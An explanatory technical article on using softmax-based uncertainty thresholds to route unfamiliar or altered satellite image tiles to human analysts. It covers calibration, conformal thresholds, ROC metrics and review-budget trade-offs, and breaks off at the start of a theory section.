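# Detecting unfamiliar and adversarial images with an uncertainty threshold

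## What an uncertainty threshold does with a satellite image

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Developers build one by training a neural network, which means adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels on many example pictures. For a new picture, the network outputs a number for each class, and these numbers yield both a predicted label and a measure of how uncertain that label is. An uncertainty threshold is a cut-off on this measure. The operator uses the label without looking at the picture if the uncertainty is below the threshold, and has a person check the picture if it is above. This is useful when there are too many pictures for people to check them all, but it works only to the extent that uncertainty is high on the pictures the classifier mislabels.

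Suppose a land-cover classifier sorts small square tiles of satellite scenes into four classes: farmland, forest, water and built-up. An analyst checks the tiles with high uncertainty. Real products have similar inputs and outputs. Google's Dynamic World, for example, maps land cover from each new scene of the European Sentinel-2 satellites, and *Dynamic World, Near real-time global 10 m land use land cover mapping* describes how users get class probabilities as well as a single best label for each pixel.

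An ordinary (in-distribution) image is the kind found in the training data. An unfamiliar (out-of-distribution, or OOD) image comes from a source, place, condition or class that the training data did not cover. Flagging an image means sending it to the analyst. A false alarm is a flag on an ordinary image, and a miss is an unfamiliar or deliberately altered image that goes through automatically.

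### From image to uncertainty score

The last layer of the network outputs one real number per class, the logit. A higher logit means a better fit to that class, but logits have no fixed scale, so the softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to one. With logits z₁ to z₄, the softmax probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄)).

Only the gaps between the four logits affect the probabilities, since adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing. The exponential turns a gap of 1 between two classes into a probability ratio of 2.7, and a gap of 4 into a ratio of about 55. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attributed the high confidence that classifiers often have on meaningless inputs to this fast growth. When they fed random noise to a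 classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

Two summaries of the four probabilities are in common use:

- The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the four, and people often call it the model's confidence. One minus this number serves as an uncertainty score.
- The entropy is H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄). It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln 4 ≈ 1.39, when all four classes have a quarter each.

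The choice between entropy and the maximum probability may not matter much. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a measure closely related to entropy, the divergence of the probabilities from an even split, and its detection results correlated highly with those from the maximum probability.

The rule for the running case flags the image if 1 − max pₖ exceeds 0.5. *Igeood* (2022) gives the same rule in terms of confidence, with an image flagged when its maximum softmax probability is at or below a threshold δ. An uncertainty threshold of 0.5 and a confidence threshold of δ = 0.5 flag the same images, except in exact ties. Both forms use only the four softmax probabilities, not the tile's location, date or sensor.

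### Three invented images

| Tile | Logits (farmland, forest, water, built-up) | Top probability | 1 − top probability | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat field | (4.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.0) | 0.91, farmland | 0.09 | 0.39 | Accept |
| Field edge with trees, a pond and barns | (1.2, 1.0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.36, farmland | 0.64 | 1.34 | Flag |
| Solar farm | (0.3, 0.0, 4.2, 0.1) | 0.95, water | 0.05 | 0.25 | Accept |

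The rule does what the operator would want on both tiles. For the wheat field, the exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 2.7, 1.6 and 1.0, which sum to about 60, so the top class has a probability of 54.6/60, or 0.91. The rule accepts the tile, and the label is right. On the mixed tile, no class has a clear lead and the entropy is close to its maximum, so the analyst decides.

The rule fails on the solar farm. Solar farms appear in neither the training data nor the list of classes, but the logit for water is far higher than the rest, so the tile is mapped as a lake. The solar farm has an uncertainty of 0.05 and the wheat field 0.09, so lowering the threshold can't flag the solar farm without also flagging the wheat field. Switching to entropy doesn't help because it ranks the two tiles in the same order. *CORE* (2026) points out that no score based only on the logits can detect an unfamiliar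 image whose logits are confident.

The logits in the table are invented, but mistaking solar panels for water is a realistic error because both are dark. *A 10-m national-scale map of ground-mounted photovoltaic power stations in China* includes a water index among its inputs because it makes panels easier to separate from water bodies. *Probabilistic graphical model based approach for water mapping* (2016) reports that many classifiers have a high probability of detecting dark ground objects as water. One example is a ginseng field that lies under black plastic film all year. Even an expert could hardly tell from the satellite image whether the field was water, and someone had to visit the site to find out. So the analyst at the end of the rule can be wrong too. These studies show that the wrong label is plausible, but they don't support the figure of 0.95. How often a real network would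 be that confident about a real solar farm would have to be measured.

### New appearances and new classes

An image can be unfamiliar because a known class looks different (covariate shift) or because it shows a new class (semantic shift). In *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024) set up both kinds of shift with satellite data. For covariate shift, they trained on tiles from western Europe and tested on tiles from eastern Europe, or trained on imagery of one disaster and tested on another. For semantic shift, they used EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 satellite tiles in ten land-cover classes. They trained on nine classes and tested on the tenth, repeating this with each class held out in turn.

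Shifts range from near to far. A different season, a worn sensor or thin cloud causes a near shift within the same satellite source, while a different satellite platform or type of sensor causes a far one. Near shifts are harder to detect because the differences are subtle. In a subpopulation shift, every kind of image was present in training but the proportions change, for instance when winter scenes were rare in the training set and are common in use.

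For the four-class map, a wheat field under snow is a covariate shift. It still has a correct label, farmland, and a good classifier may well find it. It is debatable whether the operator wants this image flagged. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that in many applications people would rather have a model that copes with mild changes of appearance than one that only reports them, and that developers design networks to keep their predictions stable under such changes. That design goal conflicts with using the predictions to detect the changes.

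The solar farm is a semantic shift, so every automatic label is wrong. This assumes a map user who needs to distinguish solar farms from other built-up land. The boundary between the two kinds of shift depends on the list of classes, and *MVT* (2025) notes that in remote sensing these lists change across regions, sensors and seasons. New classes are often the ones of most interest. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, lists new infrastructure and natural disasters among the things that OOD detection could pick out of satellite images, and adds that the area has had relatively little attention. New classes that look like old ones are the hard cases. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe how models often give images of such classes unjustifiably high confidence.

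Without an output for "none of the above", softmax has to divide all the probability among the listed classes. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), a brief on uncertainty for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explains that a model would have to learn this fifth output from data, and developers seldom have data that represents everything it would need to cover. Li and colleagues tried the extra output on a small scale. They trained a network on photographs of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then recognised bottles and cans as "other", since these resemble cups, but it did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines or keyboards more closely. An "other" class trained on airports and quarries might therefore catch a solar farm or miss it, depending on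 which training images the network treats as most similar.

### Altered images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output, often by changing pixels in ways a person would not notice. Suppose an attacker slightly changes the pixel values of the wheat field until the logits are (0.3, 0.0, 4.2, 0.1). The tile still looks like a wheat field to an analyst, but its logits are now identical to the solar farm's, so the rule accepts it as water. An earlier CSET brief describes adversarial examples as a particularly challenging kind of input, and warns that people cannot always guess which inputs will be meaningfully different for a model. Because an attacker searches for the confident logits that the solar farm produced by accident, a rule that catches most of the unfamiliar images it encounters by chance could still do badly against images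 optimised to pass.

### One number for three questions

An operator who relies on a single threshold tends to want it to show whether the label is wrong, whether the image is unfamiliar, and whether anyone has tampered with it. These are separate questions, and researchers have mostly studied them separately. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the maximum softmax probability to detect errors and unfamiliar images, which they treated as related but distinct problems with separate tests. They left adversarial images to another paper.

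An image can be unfamiliar even when its label is correct and nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the classifier correctly labels the snow-covered wheat field as farmland, with a top probability of 0.45, and the rule flags the tile. The flag is mistaken as a warning of an error but correct as a detection of an unfamiliar image, and it does not indicate whether anyone has tampered with the tile. An analyst who sees only the flag cannot tell whether to check for a wrong label, an unfamiliar image, or tampering.

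Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which concerns which of the known classes is right, from OOD uncertainty, which concerns whether the image comes from the training distribution at all. A score computed from softmax probabilities measures label uncertainty, but people use it as if it measured OOD uncertainty. The mixed tile with its trees, pond and barns has high label uncertainty but is an ordinary image. The researchers took ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and used human annotations to pick out the pictures for which several labels are correct. Average uncertainty was significantly higher on these than on other ordinary pictures. When they compared such pictures with unfamiliar ones, the unfamiliar picture had the higher uncertainty only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This comparison is demanding because it keeps only the most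 ambiguous ordinary pictures. But satellite tiles with more than one kind of land cover are common, so for a land-cover map the demanding case may be close to the usual one.

### Calibration

A common suggestion for improving the rule is to calibrate the classifier first. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1,

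P(predicted label = true label | confidence = p) = p.

Researchers measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were poorly calibrated by this measure and usually overconfident, while a small network of an older design did well. Part of their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can reduce the loss just by making the predictions more confident.

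The usual fix, which that paper made popular, is temperature scaling. It divides all logits by a constant T before applying softmax, using the T that best fits a set of held-out labelled images. With T = 2, confidence drops from 0.91 to 0.65 for the wheat field and from 0.95 to 0.72 for the solar farm, and the rule still accepts both. No other temperature would reverse their order, because the solar farm's top logit leads the other three by 3.9, 4.1 and 4.2, while the wheat field's leads by only 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0. As T increases, the rule would therefore flag the wheat field first.

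Calibration depends on the population of images as well as the classifier. Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution. If a classifier labels 1,000 ordinary tiles with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 950 right, it is perfectly calibrated at that level. If it then labels 100 solar farms "water" with the same confidence, its accuracy at that level falls to 86%, and its accuracy on the solar farms is zero. The operator could not have predicted this from the first 1,000 tiles. No setting of a four-class softmax could be calibrated on solar farms, because every label would be wrong and the confidence would have to be 0, while the largest of four numbers that sum to one is always at least 0.25.

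In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 80 distortions, 16 types at five strengths each, to two standard sets of photographs. Temperature scaling kept the calibration error low under weak distortion, but the error rose significantly as the distortion grew. They also gave pictures of letters to classifiers of handwritten digits. No digit label is correct for a letter, but most of the methods they tried still produced high-confidence predictions.

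More recent work has improved calibration on images whose appearance has changed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and locations. For single models, adding unrelated texture photographs to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images, improved calibration under shift. On several of the datasets, however, better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on ordinary images. Because measuring calibration error requires a correct label, these experiments cover only known classes in new conditions and do not show that the same method would lower a model's confidence on an image of a solar farm.

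Rudner and Toner review four broad approaches to better uncertainty estimates and find no guarantee that would survive an unforeseen shift:

- Deterministic methods train the model to be uncertain on chosen examples, and nobody can choose examples of everything.
- Ensembles train several models and use their disagreement as the uncertainty score. This often works well, but all the models may agree on the same wrong answer.
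- Bayesian methods replace each fixed parameter with a probability distribution. Exact calculation is infeasible for modern networks, and the approximations lose the guarantee.
- Conformal prediction does offer a mathematical guarantee, on the condition that images in use come from the same process as the calibration images.

For land cover, *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction* tests the last approach, conformal prediction, on Dynamic World, whose best labels for 2020 agreed with experts' labels 73.8% of the time. Conformal prediction replaces the best label with a set of labels large enough to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The researchers used 80% of 409 expert-labelled images for calibration and the rest for testing. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the true class 89% of the time, which is a good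 result for images like those in the calibration set. The method cannot work for the solar farm, because no combination of farmland, forest, water and built-up contains the right answer.

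## Setting the threshold: missed images, false alarms and analysts' time

When an operator lowers the uncertainty threshold, more images go to the analyst. Some of the added images are unfamiliar ones that the classifier would have mislabelled, and the rest are false alarms that take up the analyst's time. Whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile depends partly on how well the uncertainty score separates the two kinds and on how rare unfamiliar images are. In land-cover mapping, they may be very rare.

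### One day of 10,000 images

Suppose an operator receives 10,000 tiles in a day, 100 of them unfamiliar, and is choosing between three thresholds. The strict setting flags only the most uncertain tiles. It catches 30% of the unfamiliar tiles and flags 1% of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so the analyst has 30 + 99 = 129 tiles to review. The middle setting catches 60% of the unfamiliar tiles and flags 5% of the ordinary ones, and the cautious setting catches 90% and flags 20%. The table also includes the two extremes.

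| Setting | Caught | False alarms | Queue | Missed | Unfamiliar share of queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Strict | 30 | 99 | 129 | 70 | 23% |
| Middle | 60 | 495 | 555 | 40 | 11% |
| Cautious | 90 | 1,980 | 2,070 | 10 | 4% |
| Flag everything | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 0 | 1% |

These rates are invented, and measured rates vary widely between datasets. The table also assumes that the analyst recognises every unfamiliar image in the queue, though real analysts miss some.

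Even under the strict setting, more than three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, because ordinary images outnumber unfamiliar ones by 99 to 1. At one minute per image, reviewing the flagged images takes a little over two hours under the strict setting, a little over nine under the middle one, and 34.5 under the cautious one, which is more than four analysts can do in a working day. Each additional catch also takes more reviews as the threshold falls. Going from strict to middle adds 30 catches and 426 reviews, or about 14 reviews per catch. Going from middle to cautious adds another 30 catches but takes 1,515 more reviews, or about 50 per catch. To catch the last ten, the analyst would have to look at all the remaining 7,930 images, or 793 per catch.

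### When a lower threshold pays

Let r be the cost of one review, m the cost of one miss, and p the share of images that are unfamiliar. At a given threshold, let t be the share of unfamiliar images that the rule catches and f the share of ordinary images that it flags. The average cost per image is

C = p(1 − t)m + [pt + (1 − p)f]r.

The first term is the cost of the misses and the second is the cost of the queue. Lowering the threshold slightly raises t by Δt and f by Δf. This saves p·Δt·(m − r), since each new catch replaces a miss with a review, and it adds (1 − p)·Δf·r in false alarms. The total cost therefore falls as long as

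Δt/Δf > (1 − p)r / (p(m − r)).

If a miss costs many times as much as a review, m − r is close to m, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the increase in the catch rate, divided by the increase in the false-alarm rate, exceeds (1 − p)r / (pm).

With 1% of images unfamiliar and costs counted in reviews, the right-hand side is 99/m. If a miss costs 20 reviews, it is 4.95. The step from strict to middle gains 0.30/0.04 = 7.5 and is worth taking, while the step from middle to cautious gains only 0.30/0.15 = 2 and is not. If a miss costs 500 reviews, the right-hand side falls to about 0.2, and the step to cautious is worth taking too. Flagging everything still isn't, because that last step gains only 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. The totals agree:

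| Setting | Total cost if a miss costs 20 reviews | Total cost if a miss costs 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 129 + 1,400 = 1,529 | 129 + 35,000 = 35,129 |
| Middle | 555 + 800 = 1,355 | 555 + 20,000 = 20,555 |
| Cautious | 2,070 + 200 = 2,270 | 2,070 + 5,000 = 7,070 |
| Flag everything | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Under the same rule, a single image is worth reviewing if the chance that it is unfamiliar exceeds r/m. If one miss counts as much as 20 reviews, that threshold is 5%. The 426 images that the middle setting adds to the strict queue are therefore worth reviewing, because 7% of them are unfamiliar, but the 1,515 that the cautious setting adds are not, because only 2% are. The lecture slides *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2024) give the general rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss under the predicted probabilities. The operator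 has to estimate these percentages from images that analysts have already checked, because the classifier's uncertainty is not the chance that an image is unfamiliar.

Few operators could say how many reviews it is worth doing to avoid one miss, but a rough figure may be enough. Of the settings in the example, strict is best when that figure is between about 4 and 14, middle between 14 and 50, and cautious between 50 and 793. Two colleagues who put it at 100 and 500 should therefore both choose the cautious threshold.

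For the same detector, the best setting depends as much on the share of unfamiliar images as on how many reviews a miss is worth. If the share drops from 1% to 0.1%, the right-hand side of the rule rises about tenfold. If a miss is worth 20 reviews, even the strict setting then takes more review time than the misses it prevents are worth, and the best policy is to review nothing. If a flood or a new sensor raises the share to 10%, with a miss still worth 20 reviews, the cautious setting is the best of the three. The formula treats all misses as equally serious, but a map user may care far more about a missed flood than a missed solar farm.

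### The ROC curve, AUROC and FPR95

Researchers usually compare detectors without choosing a threshold. They plot t against f for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In the example, the curve starts at (0, 0), passes through (0.01, 0.30), (0.05, 0.60) and (0.20, 0.90), and ends at (1, 1). The curve's slope is the Δt/Δf of the cost rule, so the best threshold is at the point where the slope has fallen to the cost ratio.

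The area under this curve is the AUROC. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a higher uncertainty than a random ordinary one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Connecting the example's five points with straight lines gives an area of 0.89.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibration hardly affects it. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection*, Kashyap and Wasu (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a pair of satellite images from two dates shows a change. Recalibrating its probabilities reduced the calibration error from 0.112 to 0.068, while the AUROC went from 0.896 to 0.890.

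The other common figure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Most papers on OOD detection treat ordinary images as the "positives", so a true positive is an ordinary image that the rule accepts, and a false positive is an unfamiliar image that it accepts, which an operator would call a miss. In the example, the middle setting accepts 95% of ordinary images and misses 40% of unfamiliar ones, so the detector has an FPR95 of 40%.

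Other papers use the terms the other way round. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) estimates the false positive rate from ordinary images alone, so a false positive is a false alarm. Under that convention, FPR95 would be the share of ordinary images flagged when the rule catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. That share is 60% on the straight line between the cautious setting and flagging everything. The same detector could therefore have an FPR95 of 40% in one paper and 60% in another. The direction of the score also varies. In *CHILD* (2026), a method for medical images, a high score means the image is familiar.

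At the cautious setting, 96% of the analyst's queue consists of false alarms, despite a seemingly good AUROC of 0.89. One reason is that AUROC does not depend on p. Researchers often test on similar numbers of ordinary and unfamiliar images. With 5,000 of each, the cautious setting would produce a queue of 5,500 images, 82% of them unfamiliar. On the operator's real day, only 4% of the queue is unfamiliar, but the AUROC is the same.

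AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In the example, 85% of the area comes from false alarm rates above 20%, where the queue exceeds 2,000 images. Suppose a second detector catches 5% of unfamiliar images at a false alarm rate of 1%, 25% at 5%, and 98% at 20%. Its AUROC is also 0.89, but at a 5% false alarm rate it would catch 25 unfamiliar images a day, while the original would catch 60. FPR95 would favor the second detector, at no more than 20% compared with 40% for the first, because it describes only the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images. It also does not depend on p.

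Accuracy is even less informative when the target is rare. Kashyap and Wasu tested their change classifier on 48 patches of imagery from the Indian city of Agra, 7 of which showed a change. Its accuracy was 85.4%, the same as a program would get by calling every patch unchanged. Their counts imply that the classifier found 3 of the 7 changes and raised 3 false alarms. They describe the sample as too small to establish performance. Dietterich, discussing tests of language models, would prefer to see how many cases a system must reject to reach an accuracy of 90%, 95% or 99%. For the satellite operator, the equivalent is the length of the queue at a stated miss rate and p.

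### Thresholds from held-out ordinary images

An operator can limit false alarms without any unfamiliar images. The operator keeps some ordinary images out of training, computes their uncertainties, and sets the threshold so that no more than the permitted share exceed it. With 1,000 held-out images and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 50th highest uncertainty.

Detectors for other kinds of data use the same method. *FEND* (2026), a paper on synthetic voices in telephone calls, set thresholds for false alarm limits of 1%, 2% and 5% on one set of recordings, then measured the false alarm rates on another. They were within one percentage point of the limits. That is a loose check for the 1% limit, since a rate of nearly 2% would also pass.

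A low limit on the false-alarm rate requires many more images, because the threshold then depends on a few extreme scores. *FEND* leaves out a 0.5% limit because its 1,324 human test recordings would allow only about six false alarms, too few to compare settings. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI-generated ideas in long texts, has 80,000 human documents for setting thresholds. It sets a threshold only where it expects at least 25 false alarms, which allows limits down to about 0.03%.

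Conformal prediction, which the previous section described as a way of building sets of labels, turns the quantile into a guarantee. For N held-out scores and a false alarm limit α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest score, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) sets out for an OOD threshold. The brackets mean rounding up. For N = 1,000 and α = 5%, this is the 951st smallest score, which is again the 50th highest. Then, for a new ordinary image,

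P(uncertainty > threshold) ≤ α.

Dietterich gives an informal version of the proof. Suppose that the new image is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,001 images is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. The rule flags the image only if its score is among the top 50, and the chance of that is 50/1,001, just under 5%. The argument doesn't require the scores to follow any particular distribution, or the network to perform well.

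The 5% is an average over the held-out sets that the operator might have collected. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that the limit need not hold for the particular set in use. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows that, with a fixed held-out set, the share of new ordinary images that the rule accepts follows a Beta(N + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (N + 1)α rounded down. For 1,000 images and a 5% limit, the false alarm rate will usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%. On the invented day, that is about 370 to 630 false alarms, when the operator planned for 495. For a 1% limit, the range is roughly 0.5% to 1.7%, which is much wider relative to the target.

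Operators who need more assurance can correct for this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* adjusts the estimated rate upwards so that it is at least as high as the true rate, with a probability the user chooses. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) derives an upper bound on the false alarm rate that holds for all thresholds at once, and notes that stronger guarantees sometimes reduce the power to detect outliers, which would mean more missed images for the satellite operator.

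Satellite tiles can also break the assumption of exchangeability, because tiles cut from the same scene share weather, sensor and landscape. A thousand tiles from ten scenes therefore carry less information than a thousand tiles from separate scenes. Kashyap and Wasu, whose 2,048 patches came from only 128 scenes, compared random splits of the patches with splits that kept each scene together. Over 30 repetitions, the mean AUROC was 0.913 for random splits and 0.903 for splits by scene. The difference is small and was reversed in 10 repetitions, but keeping scenes together is a precaution that takes little effort.

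### What the guarantee does not cover

The conformal calculation uses no unfamiliar images, so it cannot limit how many of them are missed. A program that gave every image a random score would still meet the 5% limit on false alarms, but it would miss 95% of unfamiliar images.

The limit also applies to ordinary images as a whole, not to each kind separately. Suppose a tenth of the ordinary tiles show winter scenes, and the rule flags half of these and none of the others. The overall false alarm rate is 5%, but the winter part of the map is nearly unusable without an analyst. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* describes a version that keeps the error rate within the limit for each group, and an operator could apply it by fitting a threshold for each season or region. Each group then needs its own held-out images. In *IdeaLens*,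 the limit can be as low as 0.03% for all documents together, but no lower than 0.25% for any one of the eight formats.

A change of season causes more trouble if the held-out set contains only summer tiles, because winter tiles are then not exchangeable with it. Suppose that the scores of ordinary and unfamiliar images both follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the operator uses the middle setting. If winter raises all scores by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6%. The analyst then gets about 1,250 false alarms a day and catches 77 unfamiliar images, up from 60. If winter lowers all scores by the same amount, false alarms drop to about 160 and catches drop to 40. The AUROC is the same all year, because shifting all scores equally only puts the threshold at a different point on the same ROC curve.

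The operator would notice the longer queue at once. The shorter queue is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. Finding the extra misses requires checking some of the images that the rule accepted, which is slow because so few of them are unfamiliar. Even at the original middle setting, only 40 of the 9,445 accepted images are unfamiliar, or one in 236. An analyst who checked 200 random accepted images a day would find, on average, fewer than one unfamiliar image a day.

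Refitting the threshold on recent winter tiles restores the false alarm limit, provided someone has confirmed that these tiles are ordinary. *IdeaLens* measures the false alarm rate again on every new kind of text rather than assuming the original limit still holds.

### Selective prediction

Research on selective prediction evaluates the same rule by its coverage, which is the share of images that the classifier labels without help, and its risk, which is the error rate on those images. Raising the uncertainty threshold increases coverage and, if the score is useful, also increases risk. Dietterich shows a result by Geifman and El-Yaniv in which a classifier had to reject only about 15% of its test images to reduce its error rate to 5%. A prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses.

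Kashyap and Wasu ranked pairs of satellite images by the classifier's confidence. The classifier was right on 82.6% of all pairs, 94.0% of the more confident half and 99.7% of the most confident tenth. Out of 1,000 pairs, it would therefore get 174 wrong with no review. If analysts reviewed the 500 pairs it was least confident about and made no errors themselves, 30 errors would remain, about five-sixths fewer. Kashyap and Wasu warn that they did not report how many of the confident pairs showed a change. The most confident tenth could be mostly pairs with no change, so its high accuracy does not show that the classifier finds most changes.

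Risk can also be low on the invented day despite many misses. Under the strict setting, coverage is 98.7% and the 70 missed images make up 0.7% of the automatic labels. If the labels for ordinary images were all correct, the map would be 99.3% accurate even though the rule missed 70% of the unfamiliar images. The cautious setting would raise accuracy only to 99.9%.

Dietterich also notes that with a calibrated classifier, accepting only labels with a probability of at least τ gives an accuracy of at least τ among those accepted. This fails once unfamiliar images arrive, as with the solar farms in the calibration example. One arrangement on his slides accepts a prediction only if the calibrated probability is above one threshold and a separate anomaly score, which measures how far the image is from the training data, is below another. The operator then has to set two thresholds and manage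 a combined queue.

### Review budgets

The number of analysts is often fixed, which limits how many images they can review. The simplest policy is to rank the day's images by uncertainty and review the most uncertain first until time runs out. *PairAudit* (2026) uses this policy as its baseline for reviewing the output of a classifier, such as one that separates attacks from harmless activity. The baseline ranks cases by one minus the top probability, the same score as in the running case, and reviewers stop after H cases.

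Interpolating between the strict and middle settings suggests that the satellite analyst would catch about 42 of the 100 unfamiliar images in 300 reviews. Another 100 reviews would add about seven catches, but beyond the middle setting, another 100 would add only two. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proposes using this kind of calculation to decide whether more review capacity is worth paying for. It also finds that, with two classes and a fixed budget, the best policy is to review the cases with probabilities closest to 0.5. That policy would put a confident mistake like the solar farm near the bottom of the review list.

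A fixed budget keeps the queue at 300 images a day even in a difficult winter, which would lengthen the queue under a fixed threshold, but ordinary winter tiles may then push out unfamiliar ones. An attacker could also fill the queue on purpose. On a day with 1,000 unfamiliar images, a budget of 300 leaves at least 700 unreviewed, however good the ranking.

A system can't rank a whole day's images if it has to decide on each one as it arrives. *CHILD* addresses this problem for medical images. Physicians can review at most a fixed percentage of cases, and the system has to decide whether to ask about each one without seeing those still to come. If it uses up its requests early, it can't ask about later cases. Physicians give a diagnosis or say whether the case falls within the model's intended use, and the system infers from this whether the image was familiar, so they don't have to judge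 whether it resembles the training data. A satellite analyst could similarly type "solar farm" and let the system work out whether the image was familiar.

### Two rules that start from the failures

Setting the threshold at a quantile of the uncertainty scores for ordinary images fixes the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate. Two published rules instead set the threshold using labelled examples of what the operator wants to avoid.

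One comes from deepflash2, a program that outlines cells and other structures in microscope images. Griebel, Segebarth and colleagues (2021), in *Deep-learning in the bioimaging wild*, compute an uncertainty score for each image from the predictions of five networks. To set the review threshold, the user first picks a quality bar, such as a Dice score of 0.8. The Dice score measures the overlap between the program's outline and the experts', with 1 for a perfect match. The user then finds all held-out images that fall below the bar and takes the lowest uncertainty among them:

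U_min = min { U(image) : held-out images with quality below the bar }.

Scientists check every new image whose uncertainty is above the threshold, U_min. The rule is conservative because no failed held-out image has an uncertainty below U_min, but it does not limit the number of false alarms.

The weakness is that the threshold depends on a single image. If the model is as confident on one held-out failure as on the solar farm, U_min is 0.05, and the rule sends the wheat field and most of the rest of the map to the analyst. If there are few failures, the threshold may be too high. A new failure of the same kind has one chance in k + 1 of being less uncertain than all k failures in the held-out set, by the same ranking argument as in the conformal proof. With three failures, the rule would miss a quarter of new ones on average, and it takes 19 failures to bring this down to 5%. Griebel and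 colleagues had eight test images for each of their datasets, so k was at most eight. If no held-out image fails, the formula gives no threshold.

When Griebel, Segebarth and colleagues ranked images by uncertainty score, the 32 images with a different fluorescent label took the first 32 places. In the journal version of their paper, *Deep learning-enabled segmentation of ambiguous bioimages with deepflash2* (2023), they nonetheless caution that the procedure offers no formal guarantee of overall performance.

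Kashyap and Wasu plan to limit the miss rate directly when monitoring construction. They would choose the threshold that lets the model label the most area automatically while missing at most 5% of the changed pixels in a validation set. A miss is a changed pixel that the model labels as unchanged, and pixels sent for review don't count. They would then apply the same threshold to the test images and report both the miss rate and the area sent for review. They have not run any of these steps. They call the 5% limit a provisional research target that no authority has approved, and they also intend to try 1% and 10%.

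This rule allows a fixed share of failures to be missed, so it depends less on one extreme example than deepflash2's rule does, but it could create a very large workload. On the invented day, a miss limit of 10% matches the cautious setting, with a queue of 2,070 images. If the ROC curve is a straight line from that setting to its end, a 5% limit would need a queue of about 6,000 and a 1% limit about 9,200. A real curve might give shorter queues, but the operator would have to measure it in the region where each extra catch brings the most false alarms.

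The 5% limit applies to pixels, and a large warehouse covers many more pixels than a small house, so a model could miss every small house and stay within the limit. Kashyap and Wasu therefore plan to count missed buildings separately.

Both rules require labelled examples of the failures the operator expects. Labelled changed pixels are available because "changed" is one of the classes the model learns. An operator who has collected images of solar farms could set a limit on missed solar farms in the same way, but that limit would not carry over to another kind of structure missing from the training data.

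## Theory: why a model can be confident about an unfamiliar image

A classifier can be confident about an image that is nothing like its training data, because its confidence depends on how far the image is from the boundary between classes. Suppose each image is a single number x, with the training images of class A around −1 and those of class B around +1. The classifier gives B the probability σ(2x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is softmax for two classes. At x = 1, among the training images of B, the confidence is 0.88. At x = 10, where there was no training data, it is almost 1. Any confidence threshold that accepts images at x = 1 therefore also accepts every image with a larger x.

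The classifier's calculation is correct. If the two classes are equally common and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, σ(2x) is exactly the probability that an image belongs to B, given that it belongs to A or B. At x = 10 both curves are practically zero, but B's is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as high as A's, so B is almost certain if A and B are the only options. Softmax depends only on the ratio between the classes, so its output doesn't show that neither class produces such images.

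### The theorem on ReLU networks

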